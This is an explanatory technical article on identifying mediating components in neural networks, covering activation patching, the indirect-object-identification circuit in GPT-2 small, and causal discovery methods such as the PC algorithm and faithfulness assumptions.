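# Identifying mediating components in neural networks from interventional and token-level data

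## What does it mean for a component to mediate a behaviour?

A mediating component is an internal part of a neural network through which an input affects the output. The term comes from causal mediation analysis, a family of methods for working out how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the example of a drug that acts on a disease directly but also gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. Aspirin is a mediator, and understanding how the drug works requires separating the aspirin's contribution from the rest. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to language models. A change in the wording of a prompt corresponds to the drug, the model's prediction to the patient's health, and some part of the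 network to the aspirin.

Researchers look inside a network because different internal processes can produce the same output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field according to the kinds of mediator that researchers have used. One of its motivating examples is a model that refuses a request. The refusal might pass through an internal representation of toxicity, or through a part of the network that responds to any mention of certain demographic groups. The refusal alone doesn't show which, but Mueller and colleagues expect a refusal that depends on toxicity itself to generalise to new prompts much more safely.

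### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn updates these lists using two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, so the numbers at "gave" can come to depend on the numbers at "John". An MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the numbers at each position separately.

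Neither sort of component overwrites the stream. Each computes an output from the stream's current state, and the network adds that output to the stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at layer *l* as

$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $z^{l}$ is the residual stream after the layer, $a^{l}$ the combined output of its attention heads and $m^{l}$ the output of its MLP. After the last layer the network converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every text token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable that continuation. The numbers that a component produces along the way are its activation, and one complete run from prompt to logits is a forward pass.

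At each position, an attention head forms a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key at that position and at every earlier one. How closely they match determines how much weight, or attention, each position receives. The head then brings over vectors called values from the positions with the most weight. Other components can therefore influence a head by changing its queries, keys or values.

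Because components add to the stream and later components read from it, information can always bypass any particular component. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that this is true of every mediator in a transformer by construction, and that the bypass around an attention head includes the other heads in the same layer. The drug trial is similar in that the drug affects the disease with or without the aspirin, but a network has many mediators.

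### The network as a causal model

Causal researchers usually state their assumptions as a structural causal model. It has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each computed from other variables by a deterministic function. It also specifies a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. McGrath and colleagues show that a transformer fits this definition. The prompt is the exogenous variable, the activations and logits are the endogenous variables, and the network's operations are the functions. An arrow runs from one variable to another if the second variable's function takes the first as an input. Each position in the text can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so no arrow runs from a later position to an earlier one.

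An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of the value its causes would have given it. In the usual notation, do(*Z* = *z*′) replaces the function for *Z* with the constant *z*′, which removes every arrow into *Z* and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In a neural network, this means pausing a forward pass, overwriting an activation, and letting the later layers compute as usual.

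A mediator is a variable on a causal path from input to output that carries some of the input's effect. Almost any component could qualify in a weak sense, because almost all of them lie on some such path. Researchers want to know which components carry an appreciable part of a particular effect, so they need to specify that effect first.

Vig and colleagues give an example using the prompt "The nurse said that", for which a model gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of this replacement is the relative change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. We can then measure direct and indirect effects for a single neuron, meaning one number within an activation. To find the direct effect, we run the network on the "man" prompt but hold the neuron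 at its value under "nurse". Any remaining change in the ratio must come through routes that avoid the neuron. To find the indirect effect, we run the network on the "nurse" prompt but give the neuron its value under "man". The ratio can then change only because of the neuron and what it alters later in the network.

In their gender-bias experiments, Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects roughly summed to the total effect. They called this surprising because a network is not a linear system, and in other tasks the effects don't add up this way. McGrath and colleagues use the same three names differently, for the effects of altering a component while the prompt stays the same. Their total effect is the change in the output when the altered activation propagates through the rest of the network, and their direct effect is the change when every other component stays at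 its original value. For Vig and colleagues, the total effect depends only on the input, so it doesn't implicate any component.

### The wiring graph and the task graph

A researcher who studies a neural network knows in advance which variables influence which, unlike an epidemiologist who studies aspirin. The code specifies every connection, down to the value of each parameter, and the researcher can intervene at will and read all the variables at once. McGrath and colleagues describe this as almost the reverse of causal analysis in the real world. However, apart from the inputs and outputs, the variables have no obvious meaning.

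The known graph is the network's wiring graph, which shows every route along which information could flow, but it explains behaviour poorly. A post by the Stanford AI Lab observes that one can always account for a model's behaviour by walking through its operations, but that this doesn't tell anyone whether the model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. The graph worth recovering is much smaller. It contains only the components and connections that produce one behaviour, without the thousands of routes that make no difference to it. Researchers call it a circuit, or a task graph to distinguish it from the wiring graph. It is therefore a little misleading to say that a method "discovers" a causal graph inside a network, because the wiring is already known and the difficulty is deciding what to leave out.

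Another way to shrink the graph is to change its variables. The Stanford AI Lab post gives the example of a small network that adds three numbers, with the hypothesis that it adds the first two and then adds the third. The network's graph has no variable defined as the sum of the first two numbers, but a hidden unit might hold it. We can test a unit by running the network on 4, 5 and 6, saving the unit's activation, and inserting it into a run on 1, 3 and 5. If the unit holds the partial sum, the network should now output 9 + 5 = 14. When such predictions hold on all inputs, the post calls the high-level account a causal abstraction of the network. Mediation analysis is a special case. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of the framework, describes it as reducing the whole network to a chain of three variables: input, mediator and output.

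### What can serve as a mediator

A component can be any size under this definition. Mueller and colleagues compare the options by how finely each divides the network and how hard each is to search.

A network has few layers, so even slow methods can test all of them. But a layer does many jobs at once, so knowing that something happens in layer 8 explains little. Single neurons are much smaller units, and a researcher can still test them one at a time. However, a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, which makes it hard to say what it represents. Sets of neurons can express more than single neurons, but *n* neurons form 2ⁿ possible sets, which quickly becomes too many to test.

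Attention heads are a popular choice of intermediate-sized component. A model has far fewer heads than neurons, and many heads handle relations between words in recognisable ways. The drawback of using heads is that each one outputs a whole vector, and most seem to have more than one function.

A concept may also correspond to a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of many neurons, rather than to one of the network's own units. Such directions are often easier to interpret than individual neurons, but there are infinitely many candidates, and finding the right ones requires training an additional model, such as a classifier or a sparse autoencoder (a second network that re-expresses activations as combinations of a few learned features). Some representations are not directions at all. In one case the survey cites, the days of the week lie on a circle. Mueller and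 colleagues think that researchers have neglected such non-linear mediators. Their survey recommends no single unit for all purposes, and any claim to have found "the mediator" of a behaviour depends on a prior choice about what could count as one.

### Indirect object identification

The standard test case uses the 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose the task because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

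GPT-2 small does this task well as measured by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task. This figure is probably lower because the test is stricter and counts a prompt as a failure when a third word outranks both names, even if the right name outranks the wrong one.

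Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They looked for the heads that act on the output directly, then the heads that act on those, and so on towards the input. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, both counted from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and record its position |
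| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use that record to attend to "went", and so also signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", pick up the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
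| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over name-moving when the name movers are out of action |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower their logits |

The evidence for these roles is uneven, but it is good for the name movers. Their average attention to the correct name is 0.59. When the researchers simulated perfect attention to a name, that name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

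The S-inhibition heads received a more elaborate test. Their output might tell the name movers to avoid the word "John", or to avoid the place where "John" first stood. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which one signal or the other was random or reversed, and inserted the heads' activations from those prompts into ordinary runs. Reversing the position signal alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so that the model now favoured the wrong name. Across all six combinations the results roughly fitted

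$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed word signal. Position matters more than the word itself.

Other labels are assigned less strictly. Wang and colleagues say they skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. They selected backup heads using a 2% effect-size threshold that they call arbitrary, and only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. The existence of backup heads is a problem for any search that tests one component at a time.

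To check the circuit as a whole, the researchers disabled every head outside it. The average logit difference changed by 0.46, which leaves 87% of the full model's performance. This kind of score is called faithfulness, but in research on causal discovery, faithfulness is the assumption that causally connected variables show the statistical dependence their connection implies, so that opposing effects never cancel exactly. Here, circuit faithfulness means the score and causal faithfulness means the assumption. The two are unrelated, and a circuit could score 100% even in a network where many effects cancel exactly.

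The 87% also concerns only attention heads, as the MLPs stayed in place throughout. Disabling any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but disabling all the later ones at once left the model unable to do the task. So the MLPs contribute to IOI in a way that the task graph does not show.

Even so, Vaidvanathan and colleagues consider this circuit the nearest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, and the most common benchmark for methods that locate components. They credit the manual work behind it, in which researchers assigned functions to groups of heads and tested groups together. But the finding is about one small model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a sparse set of heads acting directly on the output, but some of those heads did not attend to the names at all.

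### Patching and ablation

The basic experiment behind such findings is patching, which replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another. Suppose we want to test name mover head 9.9 using the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024).

We need a counterfactual prompt that resembles the original, or clean, prompt but changes the feature under study. One example is "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". We run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save the output of head 9.9 at the final position. Then we run the model on the clean prompt, replacing head 9.9's output at that position with the saved one. The later layers compute from the altered stream, and we compare the final logits of "Mary" and "John" with those from a clean run without the replacement. Repeating this for each of the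 144 heads shows which replacements affect the answer.

Researchers call this direction noising. Denoising instead inserts clean activations into a counterfactual run to see which ones restore the answer. The two can give different results for the same head, so it isn't obvious what either one measures.

Ablation, a less precise method, removes a component's information by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. The last of these is the same operation as noising. Wang and colleagues found zeros unsatisfactory because zero is an arbitrary value, later components may rely on a head's usual average output, and the results were noisy in practice. They instead used averages over prompts with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved whatever those prompts have in common, including the fact that a name occurs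 twice. They also averaged within each sentence template so that a head would keep its information about grammar.

Patching has the advantage of letting the researcher choose what to vary. The activations for "The Colosseum is in" reflect the sentence's language, the landmark and the kind of fact in question, and ablation can disturb all of these together. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching from "The Louvre is in" varies only the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence varies only the language. But patching can miss components that respond to something both prompts share. If the counterfactual IOI prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", both it and the original contain a repeated name. A component that only detects repetition will have the same activation in each, so patching it has no effect even if the task depends on it.

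### Single runs and populations

The experiment on head 9.9 used one pair of prompts. Its result is a single-run claim that replacing this activation changed this output in this forward pass. "Name mover heads copy the indirect object" is a population-level claim, about a whole distribution of prompts. Philosophers call this the distinction between token and type causation. A particular cigarette causing a particular fire is an example of token causation, while cigarettes causing fires in general is type causation. "Token" in this sense is unrelated to the text tokens that a language model processes, and a token-level effect in a network may involve many text tokens.

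Claims about a single run of a network can be tested more directly than claims about a single patient. A doctor can never see what would have happened to a treated patient without the drug, but a researcher can run the same prompt through the same network under any number of interventions, as Vig and colleagues stress, and then average the results. Their figure of 92.6 for the nurse sentence is a unit-level result. The average total effect in GPT-2 small was about 112 over 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 professions.

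Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching supports no claim about behaviour outside the distribution of prompts used. For the IOI circuit, that distribution is narrow. It consists of 15 sentence templates, with the two names in either order, filled from a list of 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. Wang and colleagues tested prompts outside this distribution by repeating the other name as well. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the part that introduces John and Mary and the part in which John hands something over. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a control sentence that repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not explain the increase. On the prompts that repeated "Mary", the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which is absent from the original prompts,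 as well as to the second "John".

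## How can a causal graph be inferred from observations alone?

When researchers can't intervene, as is often the case in epidemiology and economics, they have to work from how variables vary together across a population. Recovering a causal graph from such data is called causal discovery.

Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, imagines a population in which anxiety and weight are each correlated with hypertension but not with each other. The natural conclusion is that anxiety and weight both cause hypertension, because if hypertension caused them, they would be correlated with each other. This reasoning uses one assumption about what correlations imply and another about what their absence implies.

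### From correlation to causation and back

According to Reichenbach's principle, if *X* and *Y* are correlated, then *X* causes *Y*, *Y* causes *X*, or something else causes both. "Correlated" here means "not independent", so the relation need not be linear.

A third variable can account for a correlation. *W* screens off *X* from *Y* if the two are correlated overall but become independent once we know *W*:

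$$P(X,Y \mid W) = P(X \mid W)\,P(Y \mid W)$$

In Pearl's drug example, patients on the drug take more aspirin overall. But among patients with a headache, those on the drug should be no more likely to take aspirin than those off it, so headache screens off the drug from the aspirin. Conditioning on a variable *W*, here headache, only requires comparing people who share a value of *W*, without intervening on anything.

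Most of the literature states the assumption more generally as the causal Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) compares this to the experimenter's practice of fixing the immediate influences on a variable so that more distant ones make no difference.

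A rule called d-separation lets us read the resulting independences off a graph. Three arrangements of three variables make up every longer path:

| Arrangement | *X* and *Y* overall | *X* and *Y* once we know *M* |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: *X* → *M* → *Y* | dependent | independent |
| Fork: *X* ← *M* → *Y* | dependent | independent |
| Collider: *X* → *M* ← *Y* | independent | dependent |

The collider behaves in the opposite way to the others. Anxiety and weight are independent in the whole population, but among people with equally high blood pressure, someone who is not anxious is more likely to be heavy, because something else must have raised their blood pressure. In general, a set of known variables blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on that path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its effects. Two variables are d-separated if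 the set blocks every path between them, and the Markov condition then implies that they are independent given that set.

The Markov condition does not guarantee the entries marked "dependent" in the table, because opposing effects might cancel. Causal faithfulness is the assumption that the only independences in the population are those that d-separation implies.

So the Markov condition lets us infer that two variables are causally connected when they are dependent, and causal faithfulness lets us infer that they are not when they are independent. In Papineau's example, we need the Markov condition to conclude that anxiety has some causal connection with hypertension, and causal faithfulness to conclude that it has none with weight, apart from their common effect.

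Both inferences also require causal sufficiency, which means that the data include every common cause of the variables under study. Papineau points out that social class might cause both anxiety and hypertension. If it did and the study omitted it, the correlations would look the same, and we would wrongly conclude that anxiety causes hypertension. Omitting an intermediate cause is less serious, because a link that looks direct may run through something unmeasured, but its direction is still right.

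Reichenbach's principle also has exceptions. Venice's water levels and London's bread prices have both risen since 1800, so they are correlated across years although neither affects the other. Papineau also discusses measurements on entangled quantum particles, whose correlations no common cause can screen off. He thinks failures of causal faithfulness are a more serious problem for defining causation by correlations, because they can arise in ordinary systems.

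### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, turns these assumptions into a procedure. Glymour and colleagues demonstrate it on a graph of four variables. Papineau's example fits the same graph if we add kidney damage as a consequence of hypertension:

anxiety → hypertension ← weight, and hypertension → kidney damage

The algorithm receives only the data and a statistical test of independence. If the test makes no mistakes, it proceeds as follows.

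1. Link every pair of variables with an undirected edge, which gives six edges.
2. Remove the edge between any two variables that are independent overall. Anxiety and weight are, so five edges remain.
3. Remove the edge between any two variables that become independent given one of their neighbours. Hypertension screens off both anxiety and weight from kidney damage, so three edges remain, all of them attached to hypertension.
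4. Repeat with two neighbours, then three, and so on. Hypertension and kidney damage stay dependent whether we know anxiety, weight or both, and the other two edges survive in the same way.
5. Look for colliders. Anxiety and weight have no edge between them but share hypertension as a neighbour. They were independent without our knowing hypertension, so it must be a collider, and both edges point towards it.
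6. Orient whatever else follows. Hypertension can't also be a collider between anxiety and kidney damage, since knowing it made those two independent. The last edge must therefore point from hypertension to kidney damage.

The algorithm recovered the true graph, including the direction of every arrow. It relied on causal faithfulness each time it removed an edge, because it treated an independence between two variables as proof that no direct connection exists between them.

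With real data, the test makes mistakes. Removing an edge in error changes which neighbours the algorithm considers later, so the output can depend on the order of the variables in the input. *Scalable Causal Structure Learning*, a review of such algorithms, describes a variant called PC-stable that avoids this by deleting edges only at the end of each stage. Another variant, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), does not require causal sufficiency and can sometimes detect that an unmeasured common cause exists. PC can handle tens of thousands of variables when the graph is sparse and the independence tests are fast.

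### Why observation cannot single out a mediator

The algorithm could orient the edge to kidney damage only because the study had measured weight. Without weight, the data would contain only one independence, between anxiety and kidney damage given hypertension. PC would find the two edges at hypertension but leave both undirected, because hypertension might mediate an effect of anxiety on kidney damage, or it might cause both.

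More data would not help. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, show this using Bayes' rule. A chain *X* → *M* → *Y* describes a population by the probabilities on the left below, and a fork *X* ← *M* → *Y* by those on the right:

$$P(x)\,P(m \mid x)\,P(y \mid m) = P(m)\,P(x \mid m)\,P(y \mid m)$$

The two sides are equal because *P*(*x*)*P*(*m* | *x*) and *P*(*m*)*P*(*x* | *m*) are both ways of writing the joint probability of *x* and *m*. A fork can therefore produce any data that a chain can, and so can the reversed chain *X* ← *M* ← *Y*. Only the collider can be distinguished from the others by observation.

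Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent, and the set of all graphs equivalent to a given one is its Markov equivalence class. Verma and Pearl showed that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no edge between them. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) restates the theorem and credits it to Morten Frydenberg as well. PC can recover only the equivalence class, even with unlimited data.

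Observations reveal even less when the mediator carries only part of the effect. In Pearl's example, the drug acts on the disease both directly and through aspirin, so every pair of variables has an edge and there is no independence to find. By Verma and Pearl's test, all six orderings of the variables are equivalent, including those in which the disease comes first, so observation alone gives no reason to call aspirin the mediator.

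Researchers get around this by adding information. They might measure another variable, as with weight, or assume something about the form of the relationships. Linear models with non-Gaussian noise, for example, can often reveal which of two variables is the cause. Knowing the order of the variables in time also helps. *MERLiN* (Weichwald, Grosse-Wentrup and Gretton, 2015), a study of methods for analysing brain recordings, uses a stimulus *S* that the experimenter has randomised, so nothing in the brain can cause it. If *S* affects a brain signal *C*, and another signal *Y* depends on *C* but is independent of *S* given *C*, then *S* must affect *Y* through *C*. This holds even if there are hidden common causes, but it assumes causal faithfulness. The method identifies only complete mediators, because a direct effect of *S* on *Y* would remove the independence it relies on.

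### When effects cancel

Causal faithfulness can fail in a system of just three variables. Take a linear model in which *X*₁ affects *X*₂ with coefficient 1, *X*₂ affects *X*₃ with coefficient −0.5, and *X*₁ also affects *X*₃ directly with coefficient 0.5:

$$X_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 = X_1 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad X_3 = 0.5\,X_1 - 0.5\,X_2 + \varepsilon_3$$

The ε terms are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, give the covariance of *X*₁ and *X*₃ in this kind of model as the direct coefficient plus the product of the coefficients along the indirect route:

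$$\operatorname{cov}(X_1, X_3) = a_{13} + a_{12}a_{23} = 0.5 + 1 \times (-0.5) = 0$$

Raising *X*₁ by one unit raises *X*₃ by 0.5 directly. It also raises *X*₂ by one unit, which lowers *X*₃ by 0.5.

Whether *X*₁ still counts as a cause of *X*₃ depends on the definition. Weichwald and colleagues say that one variable causes another only if setting the first can change the distribution of the second, so in a similar example they conclude that *X*₁ is not a cause of *X*₃ despite the arrow between them. Glymour and colleagues take an arrow to mean that the second variable would change if the first changed and everything else were held fixed. With *X*₂ fixed, each unit of *X*₁ adds 0.5 to *X*₃, so *X*₁ is a direct cause in this sense. The second definition is the relevant one for recovering a graph.

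PC gets this graph wrong. It finds *X*₁ and *X*₃ independent and deletes their edge. It keeps the other two edges because those pairs remain dependent even when conditioned on the third variable. Since *X*₁ and *X*₃ were independent without conditioning on *X*₂, PC treats *X*₂ as a collider and returns *X*₁ → *X*₂ ← *X*₃. This graph is missing one arrow, reverses another, and makes the mediator look like a common effect.

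Papineau discusses a medical version from Germund Hesslow. Birth control pills directly raise the risk of thrombosis, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk factor. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the pills would be uncorrelated with thrombosis, and the same inference would imply that thrombosis causes pregnancy.

Cancellation can also occur when only one route connects two variables. In Pearl's example, a bell rings whenever two fair coins show the same face. Each coin helps determine whether the bell rings, but the bell rings half the time whether that coin lands heads or tails. All three pairs of variables are independent, so PC would delete every edge at its first step.

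### How often does causal faithfulness fail?

The usual defence is that an exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (Meek, 1995) makes this precise by showing that any independence the graph does not imply holds only when the model's parameters satisfy a particular polynomial equation. In the example above, the equation is $a_{13} + a_{12}a_{23} = 0$. Its solutions form a surface in the three-dimensional space of coefficients, which has no volume. A graph has finitely many such equations, so their solution sets combined have no volume either. Parameters drawn from any smooth distribution would therefore have zero probability of producing an unfaithful result.

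Meek proves this for discrete variables and gives a new proof of the known Gaussian result. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a parametric form. It shows that every distribution satisfying the Markov condition has faithful distributions arbitrarily close to it, and that no region consists entirely of unfaithful ones.

But a researcher with a finite sample may not be able to tell a correlation of zero from one of 0.01. Meek remarks that the interesting problems in learning from data concern near-violations of faithfulness. Uhler and colleagues note that PC finds the right equivalence class for any particular faithful distribution given enough data, but no single sample size is large enough for all of them, because some are arbitrarily close to an unfaithful distribution.

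Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, therefore proposed a stronger assumption, called strong faithfulness. It requires every correlation that the graph does not force to zero to exceed some threshold λ in absolute value, including partial correlations, which are measured after controlling for other variables. The sampling error of a correlation is roughly 1/√*n* for *n* observations, so it is about equal to thresholds of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 at sample sizes of a hundred, ten thousand and a million.

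Unlike exact violations, near-violations occupy a nonzero volume of the parameter space. In the three-variable example, if we hold the indirect route fixed and vary the direct coefficient, any value between about 0.39 and 0.61 keeps the correlation of *X*₁ and *X*₃ within 0.1 of zero. Those values make up 11% of the range from −1 to 1, and this counts only one of the model's six correlations.

Uhler and colleagues measured how often larger graphs violate strong faithfulness. They generated 10,000 random graphs for each setting, drew the coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1, and calculated all the partial correlations. For sparse graphs of ten variables, each with two neighbours on average, the proportion that violated strong faithfulness was nearly 1 at λ = 0.1, about 0.9 at 0.01 and about 0.7 at 0.001. The proportion rose with more variables or more edges.

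Some of these violations come from weak effects, which we might not mind missing. To check, Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulations with all small coefficients excluded. This helped greatly in trees, where only one route connects any two variables and nothing can cancel. It made almost no difference when one variable affects another through many parallel mediators. For that arrangement with *p* variables in total, they prove that the proportion of violations is at least

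$$1 - (1-\lambda)^{(p-2)(2^{p-3}+1)}$$

With eight mediators (*p* = 10), this comes to about 0.64 at λ = 0.001 and more than 0.999 at λ = 0.01.

In these figures, a graph counts as a violation if even one of its correlations falls below the threshold, so a proportion of 0.9 doesn't mean that PC gets 90% of the edges wrong. The figures also depend on drawing coefficients uniformly. Uhler and colleagues note that there would be more violations if the distribution had more weight near zero, and fewer if it had more weight near ±1. The difficulty largely disappears if we already know the order of the variables. We then only have to test whether each possible arrow has a non-zero coefficient given the earlier variables, and cancellation can't hide a non-zero coefficient in that test.

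Meek's theorem is consistent with these simulations, but it offers little assurance for finite samples. It also assumes that parameters aren't tuned to particular values, and in many systems they are. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, argues that complex evolved systems are highly likely to violate causal faithfulness because they contain mechanisms for maintaining equilibrium. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, extend the point to engineered systems. In their example, gene A affects gene C directly and also affects gene B, which compensates so that C's expression stays stable when something suppresses A. Selection has pushed the coefficients towards values at which these effects cancel, which would be a coincidence under Meek's assumptions.

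Stability can also make causal faithfulness fail, even when no causal routes cancel out. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, analyses the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a constant speed by adjusting its valve. He argues that such cases should be widespread and that the usual defences of causal faithfulness don't cover them, although he does not think they undermine causal inference in general. *When Dependence Disappears* makes a related argument about nonlinear dynamical systems, whose structure can make the dependence between connected variables too weak to detect in a finite sample.

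In the gene example, even an experiment can fail to reveal the connection. Suppressing A leaves C unchanged, just as the observational data would suggest. A biologist would have to hold B fixed while suppressing A to see the direct effect.

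## What do interventions add, and how far can they replace faithfulness?

The biologist in the gene example needs two interventions at once, but even a single intervention provides information that observation can't, because setting a variable differs from observing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and brings storms, so a low reading predicts a storm. If we move the needle ourselves, the pressure no longer determines the reading, and the correlation disappears:

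$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{reading}) \neq P(\text{storm}), \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{reading})) = P(\text{storm})$$

The intervention must also affect the outcome only through its target. If patients recover faster because of the placebo effect, their recovery doesn't show that the drug works.

### Hard and soft interventions

Moving the needle by hand is a hard intervention, which cuts a variable off from its usual causes. A soft intervention changes how the variable behaves but leaves those causes in place. *Interventions and Causal Inference* (Eberhardt and Scheines, 2007) illustrates the difference with income. Assigning people an income at random would be a hard intervention. Adding $10,000 a year to their existing income would be a soft one, because their education and their parents' income still affect what they earn. Formally, a hard intervention replaces *P*(*X* | causes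 of *X*) with a distribution that ignores the causes, while a soft one replaces it with a different distribution that still depends on them. Patching is a hard intervention, since the new activation doesn't depend on anything earlier in the run.

A hard intervention can orient edges that observation leaves undirected. Suppose the data show that *M* screens off *X* from *Y*, which fits a chain in either direction or a fork. Setting *M* distinguishes the three:

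| Graph | Does *X* change? | Does *Y* change? |
|---|---|---|
| *X* → *M* → *Y* | no | yes |
| *X* ← *M* ← *Y* | yes | no |
| *X* ← *M* → *Y* | yes | yes |

In the hypertension example, an experiment that lowered blood pressure would therefore show whether hypertension mediates anxiety's effect on the kidneys or causes both conditions, even without data on weight.

An intervention that cuts a variable off from its causes also hides those causes. Eberhardt and Scheines consider a graph in which A affects B and both affect C. Randomising C makes it independent of A and B, so the results look the same as they would if neither affected C. Telling these cases apart requires another experiment, on A.

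In the worst case, recovering a graph of *N* variables takes *N* − 1 experiments if each one sets a single variable. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005, *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*) proved that about log₂ *N* + 1 are enough if an experiment can randomise many variables at once. For 100 variables, that reduces the number from 99 to 7. With soft interventions, a single experiment is enough, because they leave all the arrows in place even when many variables are changed at once. But soft interventions require more data and protect less well against hidden common causes, so Eberhardt and Scheines conclude that neither kind of intervention is stronger in general.

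All of these counts assume causal faithfulness, so the interventions supplement the assumption without replacing it.

### Pinning as a test for a direct edge

In both the chain A → B → C and the same graph with an added arrow A → C, changing A alone changes B and C, provided no effects cancel. Changing B alone changes only C, and changing C alone changes neither A nor B. As Mazaheri and colleagues point out, we therefore can't tell from the pattern of responses to single-variable interventions whether the arrow A → C exists.

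To distinguish the two graphs, we pin B (hold it at a fixed value) and change A. In the chain, C stays the same because A can affect it only through B. In the other graph, C can still change because A also has a direct arrow to it. A conditional independence test on observational data could also distinguish the graphs, but we would be relying on correlations again.

This matches the definition of a direct cause as one that makes a difference when we hold everything else fixed. Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* examines the philosopher James Woodward's version, which requires a difference only for some intervention and some fixed values of the other variables. This definition is relative to a chosen set of variables, and we can hold only those fixed.

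When every relationship is linear, we can calculate the direct effect from the sizes of the responses instead of pinning the mediator. In the cancelling model from the previous section, raising *X*₁ by one unit raises *X*₂ by 1 and leaves *X*₃ unchanged, and raising *X*₂ by one unit lowers *X*₃ by 0.5. The indirect effect of *X*₁ on *X*₃ is therefore −0.5, and since the total effect is zero, the direct effect must be 0.5. *Causal Discovery by Interventions via Integer Programming* (2024) cites earlier results showing that experiments can identify a linear model in general, without assuming causal faithfulness or causal sufficiency, provided that for every ordered pair of variables, some experiment sets the first and leaves the second free. In a nonlinear system, we can't multiply effects along a route, so we have to pin the mediator to separate the direct effect.

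### Interventional faithfulness

A weaker goal is to recover only the order in which variables influence one another. Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou (2024), in *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions*, do this by comparing each variable's distribution with and without an intervention on another variable. They assume interventional faithfulness, which requires that

$$D\big(P(X_j),\, P(X_j \mid do(X_i))\big) > \varepsilon \quad \text{exactly when there is a directed path from } X_i \text{ to } X_j$$

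where *D* measures the distance between two distributions and ε is a threshold. Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, trace the idea to a 2001 paper by Tian and Pearl, who called it influentiality.

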